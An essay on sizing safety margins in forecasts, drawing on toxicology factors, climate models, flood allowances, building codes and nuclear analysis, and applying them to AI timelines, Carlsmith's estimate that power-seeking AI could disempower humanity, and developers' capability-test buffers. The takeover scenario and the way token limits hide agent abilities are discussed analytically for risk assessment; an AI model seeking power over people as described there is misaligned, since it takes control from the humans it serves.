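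Published estimates of how many chemicals would need a factor larger than 100 range from under 5% to nearly 40%, largely because researchers chose different distributions. Martin and colleagues calculated 15–20% for safe doses based on rat studies, using the analysis they considered most suitable. That puts the factor of 100 at the 80th to 85th percentile. If the two factors of ten that make up the 100 were independent and equally uncertain, each would be at only about its 72nd to 77th percentile. Even these percentiles may be too high, because the analyses left out especially sensitive groups of people.

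A large, round number is therefore weak evidence that a margin is cautious. A forecaster who multiplies a compute requirement by ten for inefficient algorithms and by ten again for unknown obstacles may have reached the 99th percentile or barely passed the median, depending on how large those two effects could plausibly be.

### Shading every step of an argument

Compounding also affects probabilities. If an argument has six steps and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Lowering each probability to 70% to sound modest gives 12%, while raising each to 90% to be safe gives 53%. Few readers would dispute a change of ten percentage points to any one step, but the two results differ by a factor of more than four.

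The best-known AI argument of this kind is in Carlsmith (2022), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in April 2021. An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue objectives | 65% |
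| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones with the intended objectives than flawed ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some of the flawed systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

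Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objected that this method tends to give answers that are much too low. Critics call this error the multiple-stage fallacy. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain avoid probabilities close to 100%. If they give each of *n* steps about 50%, multiplying gives about one in 2ⁿ. Whatever the argument is about, three steps give about 12.5% and six give about 1.6%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures.

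Soares's probabilities for a three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares's estimates for all six steps multiplied to 69%, although the conclusion was the same. Soares took the difference as a sign that knowing about the problem hadn't been enough to avoid it fully.

Later steps should be expected to have high probabilities mainly because the steps have common causes. For example, there might be an even chance that the world is bad at handling dangerous technology. If it is, each of six premises has a 95% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 65% chance. Each premise is then 80% likely on its own. If the premises were independent, the chance that all six are true would be 26%, but it is 41% because they tend to be true together. Once five have come true, the world is probably bad at handling dangerous technology, so the sixth is 91% likely, and a forecaster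 who still gives it 80% is ignoring the evidence from the first five.

Carlsmith anticipated much of this, warning that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true, that adding premises can push the answer down, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. The estimate is therefore a lower bound. To check whether the number of premises affected the answer, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises and kept the probabilities consistent across both.

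In reply to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some conclusions require several separate things to happen. For example, someone estimating the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should multiply small probabilities. Shortening an argument can hide such requirements. If a common cause links the premises, Carlsmith would rather make that cause a premise and estimate its probability.

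Soares suggested testing the method on the opposite conclusion. Humanity's survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival, so the same cautious habit now produces a high estimate of catastrophe. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three, and that this argument depends mainly on whether all three are necessary. The exercise is still useful, because a forecaster who gets 5% for catastrophe from one chain and 22.5% for survival from the other has to work out which premises are wrong.

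Some evidence suggests that multiplying steps lowers people's answers. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, reviewed Carlsmith's premises. Their median probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for all six being true was 1%. Part of this gap may come from combining different people's answers, since the product of a group's medians can differ from its median overall answer even if each person is consistent. Both figures were well below Carlsmith's, so method alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

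A doubt about one premise should change only that premise's probability. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that power can be useful for many goals without an AI being willing to take it from all of humanity. Thorstad would find money useful but still wouldn't rob a bank, because other things matter too. The argument bears on the third and fourth premises. If a reader lowers only the fourth, from 65% to 30%, Carlsmith's 5% estimate falls to 2.4%. Lowering the other premises for the same reason would count the doubt several times.

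### Margins in opposite directions

When margins push in opposite directions, their net effect can be small even if each margin is large or uncertain. For example, Kokotajlo's slower doubling time and lower target for coding uplift partly cancelled, and together they moved the date by only two or three months.

The earlier bell-curve forecast had a median six years away and a standard deviation of three years. Suppose a forecaster notices that the model omits data shortages, which should add about two years, and AI's help with research, which should remove about two. The two margins cancel, so the forecaster publishes the original forecast.

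The margins cancel, but neither effect is exactly two years, so their uncertainties still add. If each effect has a standard deviation of two years, and they are independent of each other and of the original errors, the total standard deviation is √(3² + 2² + 2²), or about 4.1 years.

| Years from now | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two margins of exactly two years | 2.2 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
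| Two margins, each uncertain | 0.7 | 6.0 | 11.3 |

The median is right in both rows, so someone who plans around it wouldn't notice the error. A security team that uses the cost-ratio rule and prepares for the 10th percentile would aim to be ready in 2.2 years, believing it had a 10% chance of being late when the real chance is about 18%.

The forecaster can avoid this by giving each margin a range and drawing a value from each range in every run of the simulation. If the two effects tend to be large together, perhaps because faster research uses up data sooner, their errors partly cancel and the forecast needs less widening. The forecast needs more widening if large data shortages tend to occur when AI gives little help.

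## When a margin stands in for a process the model leaves out: climate science

Giving a margin a range doesn't help much if the missing effect grows over time and the margin stays the same size. Climate scientists have run into this problem repeatedly because they forecast a century ahead with models that omit processes they know exist. Several times, they or the officials who relied on them have used a number in place of the missing process, and enough time has passed to check some of those numbers.

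### Flux adjustments

A coupled climate model joins a model of the atmosphere to a model of the ocean, and the two exchange heat, fresh water and momentum. In most coupled models of the mid-1990s, the simulated climate drifted away from the real one even when greenhouse gases were fixed at present levels. Modellers therefore used flux adjustments, which are set amounts of heat and water added to or removed from the ocean, to cancel the drift.

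In its 2001 *Working Group I* report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, said the adjustments corresponded to no physical process and were often as large as the model's own average fluxes.

An adjustment that corrects a model's temperature can still leave its predicted warming wrong. Suppose a patch of sea gains 15 units of heat and loses one unit for each degree of its temperature, so it settles at 15 °C. In a faulty model, it loses two units per degree and settles at 7.5 °C. The modeller adds 15 units of heat to bring the simulated sea up to 15 °C. Greenhouse gases then add three more units. The real sea warms by 3 °C, but the simulated one warms by only 1.5 °C because it still loses two units per degree. If the simulated sea had lost too little heat per degree, the model would have exaggerated the warming instead.

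MIT researchers Nakamura, Stone and Marotzke tested this by deliberately introducing an error into a climate model and then adjusting the model to offset it. The model still predicted future climates badly. The 1994 *Science* article *Climate modeling's fudge factor comes under fire* reported the result.

Modellers had a reasonable case for the adjustments. Sea ice reflects sunlight, so its loss amplifies warming, and a model that starts with the wrong amount of ice may get this amplification wrong. *The seasonal cycle in coupled ocean-atmosphere general circulation models* (2000) compared 17 coupled models and found that the nine adjusted ones came within 2 °C of observed air temperatures over the oceans on average, while the others were off by up to about 6 °C over large areas. This is only weak evidence that the adjusted models forecast well, since modellers had chosen the adjustments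 to produce a good match. In *Effect of flux adjustments on temperature variability in climate models* (2000), Duffy, Bell and colleagues found no evidence for critics' suspicion that adjustments might suppress natural swings in temperature, which would make human influence look too certain.

Modellers eventually eliminated most of the adjustments by improving the atmosphere and ocean components until the heat roughly balanced without them. The British model HadCM2 needed adjustments, but its successor HadCM3 kept sea-surface temperatures generally within 2 °C of observations after about a century of simulation without any. Adjusted models still matched the present climate more closely, but the IPCC saw an advantage in the unadjusted ones because they were physically consistent and their remaining errors were visible.

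Flux adjustments stayed in use longer in short-range forecasting. GFDL (2017), a presentation from a US government climate laboratory, still includes a flux-adjusted version alongside the standard version of a model for forecasts from a season to a few years ahead. A fixed correction is easier to defend over a few months than over a century, because the error it cancels has less time to change.

### The missing ice in the 2007 sea-level forecast

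Ice sheets raise sea level by melting at the surface and by sliding into the ocean. In 2001 the IPCC judged it very unlikely that rapid changes in ice flow would speed up sea-level rise this century. Then glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica began to accelerate, and scientists couldn't explain it with the available models.

For its next report, the IPCC (2007) projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, across six emissions scenarios. For the recent acceleration in ice flow it included a constant 0.32 millimetres a year, which comes to 3.5 centimetres over 110 years. It also worked out what would happen under two other assumptions:

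- If the acceleration was temporary and faded over the following decades, the sea would rise 2 centimetres less.
- If the extra flow grew in proportion to global warming, the upper end of the range would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres.

The IPCC stressed that it couldn't say how likely any of the three was. The constant could be 2 centimetres too high or 10 to 20 centimetres too low, so it wasn't a neutral choice even though it lay between the other two.

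A forecaster who checked the constant against a decade of measurements would have had no reason to replace it. Suppose the ice contribution starts at 0.32 millimetres a year and grows by 3% annually. The constant would be only half a millimetre too low after ten years, but about 23 centimetres too low after 110.

The report did warn that "larger values cannot be excluded", as quoted in GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*. But an engineer designing a sea wall needs an upper figure, and the only one in the headline range was 59 centimetres.

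According to Brysse and colleagues, the IPCC could have called the range a probable lower bound, or published rough estimates from simpler methods alongside it. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Several IPCC authors said in interviews that their decision was the best possible with the information they had. Much of the newer research had missed the deadline.

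In 2021 the IPCC instead gave a main range for sea-level rise that covered the processes scientists understood reasonably well. It showed a much higher rise from poorly understood ice-sheet processes as a separate case that was unlikely but would have severe consequences. A planner can use the main range for a beach café and also consider the higher case for a nuclear power station.

### Nordhaus's 25%

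The economist William Nordhaus built DICE, a model that compares the cost of cutting emissions with the harm from warming. It expresses the harm as a share of world output that rises with the square of the temperature increase. For the 2013 version, Nordhaus added 25% to the damages that studies had put a price on. The addition was meant to account for omissions, including lost biodiversity, ocean acidification, extreme events, changes in ocean circulation, catastrophes and uncertainty.

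Unlike the IPCC's constant, this margin grows with warming. When warming doubles from 3 °C to 6 °C, the priced damages quadruple, and so does the margin. This assumes that the omitted damages follow the same curve as the priced ones. If they were 25% of the priced damages at 3 °C but grew with the cube of warming, they would be 50% at 6 °C. No fixed percentage would match the damages from a sudden collapse at some threshold either.

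Nordhaus had defended the smooth curve by citing a survey of tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. He took the survey to show that no critical tipping point would play out within 300 years unless warming reached at least 3 °C. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) criticises this use of the survey. Even if his reading is right, the survey gives no reason to trust a smooth curve above 3 °C.

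The 25% was a judgement, and later revisions suggest it was too small. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, put the damage from 3 °C of warming at 3.12% of world output, made up of three parts:

| Part of the estimate | Share of world output at 3 °C |
|---|---|
| Damages from existing studies | 1.62% |
| Tipping points, from a separate study | 1.00% |
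| Judgemental addition for other omissions | 0.50% |

A 25% addition to the first figure would have been about 0.4% of output. When researchers estimated tipping points separately, the damage from those alone was about two and a half times as large. Barrage and Nordhaus made the remaining margin larger even though it no longer had to cover tipping points, citing uncertainty, newer research and impacts that nobody had reliably measured.

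The new total is about 50% larger than the 2.1% that Nordhaus reported for the 2016 version in *Revisiting the social cost of carbon*. Barrage and Nordhaus also warn that they calibrated the curve for warming of 1 to 4 °C.

Another comparison suggests a larger gap. *Few and not so far between*, a statistical analysis of many published damage estimates, found that duplicated studies and missing variables had led to underestimates of how fast damages rise with temperature. Putting its preferred damage curve into the 2013 version of DICE tripled or quadrupled the social cost of carbon, the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. This comparison doesn't test the 25% margin alone, because the new curve also changes the damages that Nordhaus had counted, and the size of the correction depends heavily on speculative estimates for warming above 4 °C. But if the analysis is roughly right,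 a 25% margin was far too small to cover the errors in the model.

### England's 20% on river floods

In the 1990s, British officials knew that climate change might make rivers flood more severely, but had little idea by how much. Based on early modelling of just two river basins, the Thames and the Severn, the government advised flood managers to test their plans against peak flows up to 20% higher over the next 50 years. Researchers then modelled ten catchments (the areas that drain into each river) and found that most increases stayed below 20% until the end of the century, which seemed to confirm that the figure was cautious.

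By 2006 the allowance had become a flat 20% for every river and every year from 2025 to 2115. Defra, the environment department, then commissioned a larger study of 154 catchments across Britain. *Regionalised impacts of climate change on flood flows* concluded that the allowance was no longer precautionary. The allowance still covered nearly all the rivers in the 2080s under the middle result from 16 climate models, but it was too small for most of them under the 90th percentile. For the worst-affected river, 60% of the climate scenarios increased flood flows by more than 20%.

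Rivers also responded very differently to the same change in rainfall. Some catchments damped its effect, while others turned a small increase in rain into a much larger increase in flooding. A uniform margin was therefore bound to cause too much building in some places and too little in others.

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, replaced the 20% in 2011 with allowances that vary by region and period. Reynard, Kay and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of climate change guidance for fluvial flood risk management*, list them for 11 regions, including these:

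| Region | 2020s, 50th percentile | 2020s, 90th percentile | 2080s, 50th percentile | 2080s, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northumbria | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Thames | 10% | 25% | 25% | 70% |
| South-west England | 10% | 25% | 30% | 85% |
| South-east England | 10% | 25% | 35% | 105% |

For the 2020s, the 90th percentile is 20% or 25% in every region, so the old allowance was fairly cautious. For the 2080s, the median is between 20% and 35%, so the same allowance is at best a middling estimate. Its size hadn't changed, but the effect it stood for had grown. (The 90th percentile for the 2080s also assumes high emissions, which accounts for some of the increase in that column.)

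A larger constant would have helped less than it seems. The Defra study found that, for floods expected once in 20 years, no more than 10% of scenarios would exceed an allowance of about 27% in 90% of catchments. The later regional figures for the 2080s, which draw on newer climate projections, exceed 27% at the 90th percentile in every region.

Since 2021 the allowances have applied to smaller areas. They draw on *Climate change and peak river flows*, in which Kay, Rudd and colleagues estimated the change in peak flow for every square kilometre of the river network. Under the government's current guidance, *Flood risk assessments*, developers use the 70th percentile for essential infrastructure, the 50th for most other buildings, and the 95th to test major projects against a credible worst case.

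Builders can also postpone part of the decision. If they give a flood wall wide footings now, a later generation can raise it without rebuilding it, so the size of today's margin matters less. Postponing isn't always practical, however. In one English town, engineers enlarged the culverts under a main road by the full 20% immediately, because digging up the road again would have cost far more.

Reynard and colleagues credit the flat allowance with getting climate change into flood planning early, when the science could support little more. The Environment Agency had built the 20% into its flood maps for much of the country, so developers and local councils had to commission new modelling when the allowance changed. A crude margin can be a sensible start, but it needs a review date.

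### Do climate scientists err toward less drama?

The sea-level range, the 25% and the flood allowance were all too small, or probably too small, and each error made climate change look less dangerous. This fits the argument of Brysse and colleagues that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama", which they define as demanding stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones.

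They base the argument on several comparisons between forecasts and outcomes. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than in any of the models behind the 2007 report. None of the IPCC's projections up to then included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

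Other cases don't fit the pattern of underestimation. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred. Later temperature projections were about right. The IPCC's conclusions on hurricanes were close to those of an independent expert group, though slightly more forceful. The reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite also share much of their data, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies. Alexis Berg, a Harvard researcher who reviewed a newspaper article for Science Feedback, rejected the idea that the field had badly underestimated climate change, and said its projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

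The mid-1990s sea-level projections also proved remarkably accurate when compared with 30 years of satellite data, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. heise online's *Climate change* gives a projected rise of 8 centimetres and an actual rise of 9. But the projection had underestimated the contribution from ice sheets by 2 centimetres, so the other contributions must have been about 1 centimetre too high in total. These errors partly cancelled, but they may not continue to if the ice sheets lose ice faster.

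Even where forecasts were too low, the cause may be missing processes rather than a dislike of drama. Modellers tend to leave out processes they can't yet quantify, and if most of these amplify warming or its effects, the forecasts will be too low whatever the modellers' temperament. Brysse and colleagues would reply that declining to estimate a process is itself a way of avoiding drama, and they call it the ultimate form of under-prediction. The ice-sheet decision fits both explanations. The difference matters when correcting a forecast, because a general reluctance to alarm people would justify moving every estimate in the same direction, while missing processes have to be examined one at a time.

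### Three questions about a missing process

An AI forecaster who adds a margin for something the model leaves out can ask what the missing process is, which way it pushes the result, and whether its effect grows with time. If the forecaster can't name a process, the margin is only an allowance for unknown errors.

Processes left out of a model can push its forecast in different directions, as data bottlenecks and hardware automation do in the case of the AI Futures Project's model. A single margin for "things the model ignores" would hide this difference.

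Growth over time is the easiest of the three to overlook. Suppose a model assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year, but a shortage of training data will limit that growth to fivefold. The forecaster knows about the shortage and adds one year to every date.

| Growth in effective compute needed | Model's forecast | With the data shortage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 0.9 years |
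| 10,000x | 4.0 years | 5.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000,000x | 6.0 years | 8.6 years | 2.6 years |

The extra year is about right for the first milestone and much too short for the third. Lengthening every wait by 43% would work for all three, because the shortage slows growth by a constant factor. If the shortage got worse as developers used up the remaining data, even a fixed percentage would eventually be too small, and the forecaster would have to include the shortage in the model.

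A constant margin is right for some omissions. If a fire at a chip factory stops deliveries for six months and growth then resumes at its old pace, every later milestone arrives about six months later. Lifland's takeoff adjustments sensibly accounted for a growing effect by changing the three-year probability much more than the one-year probability.

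## Sizing a margin from failures and past errors

A forecaster may know which way a margin should push a date, and whether it should grow over time, but still have to guess its size. Structural engineers once guessed too. Until the 1960s, American building codes required the calculated stress in a beam to stay below a fraction of the stress at which the material gives way. A limit of 60%, for example, is a safety factor of 5/3. According to NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history of how the codes changed, the people who wrote the standards chose these factors from experience, and nobody knew what risk of failure remained.

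This worked while building methods changed slowly enough for engineers to learn from mistakes. Then a series of earthquakes and hurricanes, and the collapse of an arena roof in Hartford after a winter storm, exposed weaknesses in the codes. By then engineers had started to describe loads and strengths with probabilities, which gave them a way to calculate the factors.

### From a safety factor to a failure rate

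A beam fails if the load on it exceeds its strength, and both vary. Suppose beams have an average strength of 150 units with a standard deviation of 15, and the loads on them average 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The average gap between strength and load is 50. If the two vary independently, the gap has a standard deviation of √(15² + 20²) = 25, so its average is two standard deviations above zero. Engineers call this number of standard deviations the reliability index. If strength and load follow bell curves, an index of 2 means 2.3% of the beams fail.

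Beams with an average strength of 175 would have an index of 3 and a failure rate of about 0.13%. With better data, engineers can reach the same index using less material. If new records showed that the load's standard deviation was only 8, the gap's standard deviation would fall to 17, and an average strength of 151 would be enough.

In 1980 the US National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, used this index to work out factors for a national building code:

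1. It calculated the index for many beams, columns and other parts that met the existing codes.
2. It took typical values as targets: 3.0 for the weight of a building plus its occupants or snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for those with earthquakes.
3. It looked for load factors that would bring new designs close to these targets. Ellingwood, MacGregor and colleagues (1982), in *Probability Based Load Criteria*, describe this step as a constrained optimisation, a search for the best values that satisfy fixed conditions.
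4. It left the committees for steel, concrete and other materials to choose their own resistance factors, which reduce the calculated strength to allow for weak material or imperfect theory.

The result is called load and resistance factor design. Someone designing an ordinary floor never sees the probabilities and mainly has to check that

resistance factor × calculated strength ≥ 1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load

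The dead load is the weight of the building. The live load is people and furniture, which are harder to predict, so it gets the larger factor. With a resistance factor of 0.9, a floor that carries 50 units of each needs a strength of 156, while a floor with 80 units of dead load and 20 of live load needs 142. The old factor of 5/3 would have required 167 for each floor.

A single factor can also be far too small when two loads oppose each other. In one of the Bureau's examples, a structure's weight compresses its base by 400 pounds per square inch while the wind stretches it by 500. The material can withstand twice the remaining tension of 100, so the safety factor appears to be two. But if the wind load rises by 20%, the tension doubles to 200 and the base fails. Engineers have attributed the collapse of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this mistake. The 1980 factors multiply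 the weight by 0.9 and the wind by 1.3, which gives a tension of 290, so the design fails the check. An AI forecast is fragile in the same way if its margins for data shortages and for AI's help with research cancel out.

Taken literally, an index of 3.0 means about a 1 in 740 chance of failure, and 1.75 means 1 in 25. The Bureau treated the index as a relative measure because engineers seldom know the exact probability distributions. It also couldn't tell whether the index was low for wind and earthquakes because the calculations were pessimistic or because the buildings were less safe. It kept the existing levels and left the question to the profession.

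The targets therefore came from experience. The Bureau could use existing designs as a benchmark because engineers had put up many similar buildings, most had stood for years, and investigators had studied the ones that fell. Engineers also had long records of wind and snow.

AI forecasters have few past failures and errors to size a margin from. There will be only one first Automated Coder, so they have no earlier arrivals to compare with forecasts. They can check forecasts of benchmark scores and time horizons more often, but the technology changes between checks. They can still follow the same order of steps. They first use the cost-ratio rule to set a target failure rate, such as a 10% chance that the security team is late, and then calculate the margin from an estimate of the spread, which is the difficult part to get right.

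### Nuclear safety and the 59-run rule

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to calibrate a margin from, so engineers simulate them with computer codes. Traditionally, they gave the important inputs pessimistic values, ran the code once and checked that the result stayed below a safety limit.

Such margins compound quickly. The Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a UK nuclear industry guide, gives the example of a radiation dose that comes out 1,000 times too high because an analyst made each of three inputs ten times worse than the best estimate. *Understanding and Effectively Managing Conservatisms in Safety Analysis of Nonreactor Nuclear Facilities* (Modarres, Krahn and O'Brien, 2021) applied a probabilistic method to two case studies and found that the excess margin could be tenfold or more.

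The guide lists four symptoms of too much caution in a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe:

- The safety case is bigger, more complex and more expensive than expected.
- It identifies many shortfalls, although a similar or more hazardous plant has few or none.
- It requires far more safety measures than such a plant has.
- The plant's owner and others don't believe it.

The guide points out that each symptom can have other causes. In one case where the cause was excess caution, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, and the plant installed a system to keep people out whenever fuel was there. When staff tested the system by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened. The system was working, but the radiation was too weak to trigger it.

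Excess caution can also make a plant more dangerous. Unnecessary equipment needs maintenance, which exposes workers to radiation, and a complicated safety case can delay the removal of hazardous material. Pessimistic figures can hide where the largest risks are, as in the earlier example of a plant with one safety system switched off.

Nuclear regulators have increasingly accepted an alternative called best estimate plus uncertainty, which Bucalossi, Petruzzi and colleagues (2010) compare with the older approach to licensing plants. Analysts take a realistic model, give each important input a probability distribution, run it many times with random draws from those distributions, and compare the upper end of the results with the safety limit. In 1989, the US regulator began to allow this method for loss-of-coolant accidents. Analysts still include some deliberate pessimism by assuming that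 additional safety equipment fails during the accident.

Each run can take a lot of computing, so analysts want to know how few they need. A common standard is 95% confidence that the reported figure is at least as high as the 95th percentile of the possible results. Any single run has a 95% chance of falling below that percentile. The chance that every run falls below it is 5.1% for 58 independent runs and 4.9% (0.95⁵⁹) for 59, so an analyst needs at least 59 runs to meet the standard by reporting the highest result.

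The rule works for any number of uncertain inputs and any continuous distribution of results. It also adds a small margin, because the highest of 59 results lies on average at about the 98th percentile. More runs reduce this margin. With 105 runs, an analyst can report the second-highest result with 97% confidence.

But the 59 runs only cover uncertainty in the inputs. *Regulatory Challenges Posed by the “Best-estimate Plus Uncertainty” Methodologies* (Mendizábal and Pelayo, 2008) separates this from imperfections in the model, which analysts handle by choosing settings that bias the result in the safe direction. If the code contains an error or omits a physical process, every run has the same fault, however many runs there are. The rule also assumes that the input distributions are right. Mendizábal and Pelayo, who worked for Spain's nuclear regulator, wanted inspectors to check that analysts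 hadn't made these distributions too narrow on the dangerous side.

They also wanted regulators to watch what happens when analysts repeat the calculation with new random numbers. Suppose a plant's true 95th percentile equals the safety limit. One set of 59 runs has a 4.9% chance of staying below the limit, but an analyst who tries ten sets has about a 39% chance that at least one will.

AI forecasters can run their models thousands of times, so they rarely have too few runs. Their problem is that all the runs may share a wrong assumption, which the rule doesn't cover. If every run assumes that time horizons grow superexponentially, the 95th percentile of the results doesn't account for the possibility that they don't.

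### Widening a range to match past errors

One way to allow for errors that a model can't reveal is to look at how wrong similar estimates have been. The Safety Directors Forum's guide describes a safety case whose writer didn't do this. The writer knew that the plant had had two fires in ten years, but argued that new precautions would prevent any more and assumed a rate of one fire in 10,000 years. The record suggested one in five years. The precautions may well have reduced the risk, but the writer was assuming a 2,000-fold reduction.

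Physicists have a formula for this kind of correction. The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration that publishes reference values for particle physics, often has to combine measurements that disagree by more than their error bars allow. It divides each measurement's distance from the average by its error bar, squares the results and adds them up. The total is called chi-squared. If the error bars are right, chi-squared should be around N − 1 for N measurements, so the group calculates

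S = √(chi-squared / (N − 1))

If S is greater than 1, the group normally multiplies the error on the average by S. For example, three experiments might give 10, 12 and 14, each with an error of 1. The average is 12, chi-squared is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, and S is √(8/2) = 2. The error on the average therefore doubles from about 0.6 to 1.2, while the average stays at 12.

The group enlarges all the errors equally because it doesn't know which experiment went wrong. But the formula only measures disagreement. If all three experiments shared a faulty assumption, they might agree closely and S would be small.

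Later, better measurements can reveal such shared errors. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared older published values with more recent ones and found that physicists had consistently made their ranges too narrow. In 1941, for instance, the recommended speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so the error was four times the stated uncertainty.

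*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) looked for the same pattern in other fields, including forecasts of population and energy use. Large errors were much more common than a bell curve predicts. Shlyakhter proposed that analysts widen new ranges by a default factor taken from the historical record, much as engineers use safety factors.

An AI forecaster could do the same with a record of misses. Suppose someone has made ten forecasts, each with an 80% range. About two outcomes should have fallen outside the ranges, but five did. A forecaster with accurate ranges would miss five or more only about 3% of the time.

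1. On a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the median.
2. These ranges caught only half the outcomes, and a range that catches half extends 0.67 standard deviations. The true standard deviation is therefore about 1.28 / 0.67 = 1.9 times what the forecaster assumed.
3. The forecaster's new forecast for the Automated Coder has a median of 6 years from now and an 80% range from 3 to 12 years, which is a factor of two in each direction. Widening by ratios avoids dates in the past. The factor becomes 2^1.9, or about 3.7, and the range becomes 1.6 to 22 years.

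The median hasn't moved, but a security team that plans around the 10th percentile now has 1.6 years instead of 3.

This is better than picking a round number, but less precise than it looks. Five misses in ten are consistent with a long-run miss rate from 19% to 81%. At 19% the forecaster wouldn't need to widen the range, and at 81% the multiplier would be more than 5 instead of 1.9.

The correction also depends on the shape of the error distribution. If the chance of an error falls off exponentially with its size, which is closer to what Shlyakhter found, the same record implies a range of 1.2 to 30 years. More extreme percentiles also need a larger correction. A 98% range would need to be 3.1 times as wide (in logarithms) as the forecaster first thought, compared with 2.3 times for the 80% range.

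The forecaster should also check the direction of the misses. If AI progressed faster than expected in all five cases, as it did in Cotra's forecasts, the median needs to move earlier, because widening the range alone would leave it too late. The misses may also share a single cause. If one unexpected speedup in AI progress caused all five, they are much weaker evidence of how often surprises happen than five independent misses would be.

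### Buffers between capability tests and danger

AI developers also use margins when they test whether a model has become dangerous. They want the test to raise an alarm before the model reaches the dangerous level, so they have to decide how early the alarm should come.

Anthropic (2023) quantified this buffer in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The company would test its models every time effective compute grew fourfold, and aimed to design tests that a model would trigger while it still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Suppose a model falls just short of triggering one test. By the next test it has four times the effective compute, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before it becomes dangerous. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the company has about two months before that happens.

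Anthropic chose six because it was larger than four, so the buffer was sized to cover growth between tests. Anthropic had no record of past errors to show how far the tests themselves might underestimate a model. The company acknowledged that nobody could truly put an upper bound on what a model can do. It partly allowed for this when scoring its tests for autonomous abilities, where a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and the alarm went off if it passed half the tasks.

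The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. Anthropic still considered a precise buffer a worthwhile goal, but thought the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to determine how large it should be. The company replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It also raised the longest interval between tests for improvements made after training, from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly.

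The July 2026 version has no numerical buffer. Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months, with its evidence and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. Dropping a number nobody could defend was reasonable, but outsiders can't easily tell whether an informal margin has shrunk, whereas they could compare a factor of six with the pace of progress.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* set an alert threshold meant to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. If faster progress made the buffer too small, the company could test more often or change the threshold. This at least bases the size of the margin on something measurable.

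OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches the level it calls Critical. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI reported that the model's results on early cybersecurity tests were too strong to rule out this level. If a developer acts as soon as it can't rule out a danger, its margin automatically grows when its tests are less precise, because it acts earlier. This protection depends on the developer recognising how imprecise its tests are.

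Testers usually limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, an AI agent can process and produce on each task. This limit can lead them to greatly underestimate what the agent can do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that when AISI raised the limit on its narrow cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

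Using the lower limit, the institute had earlier estimated that these horizons doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so a tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated the models by about a year's progress.

A low token limit affects long tasks most, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. A simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model the institute tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If an agent runs out of tokens on such a task, its failure doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

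Newer models also gain more from a higher token limit than older ones. For models released over the past year, the estimated growth in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A buffer based on how much the tests underestimated last year's models would therefore be too small for this year's. Developers who test in stages to save money also face this problem. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says developers may start with part of a benchmark and test further if the results come close to a level of concern. If the token limit in the first stage is too low, a model may score too low to trigger the second.

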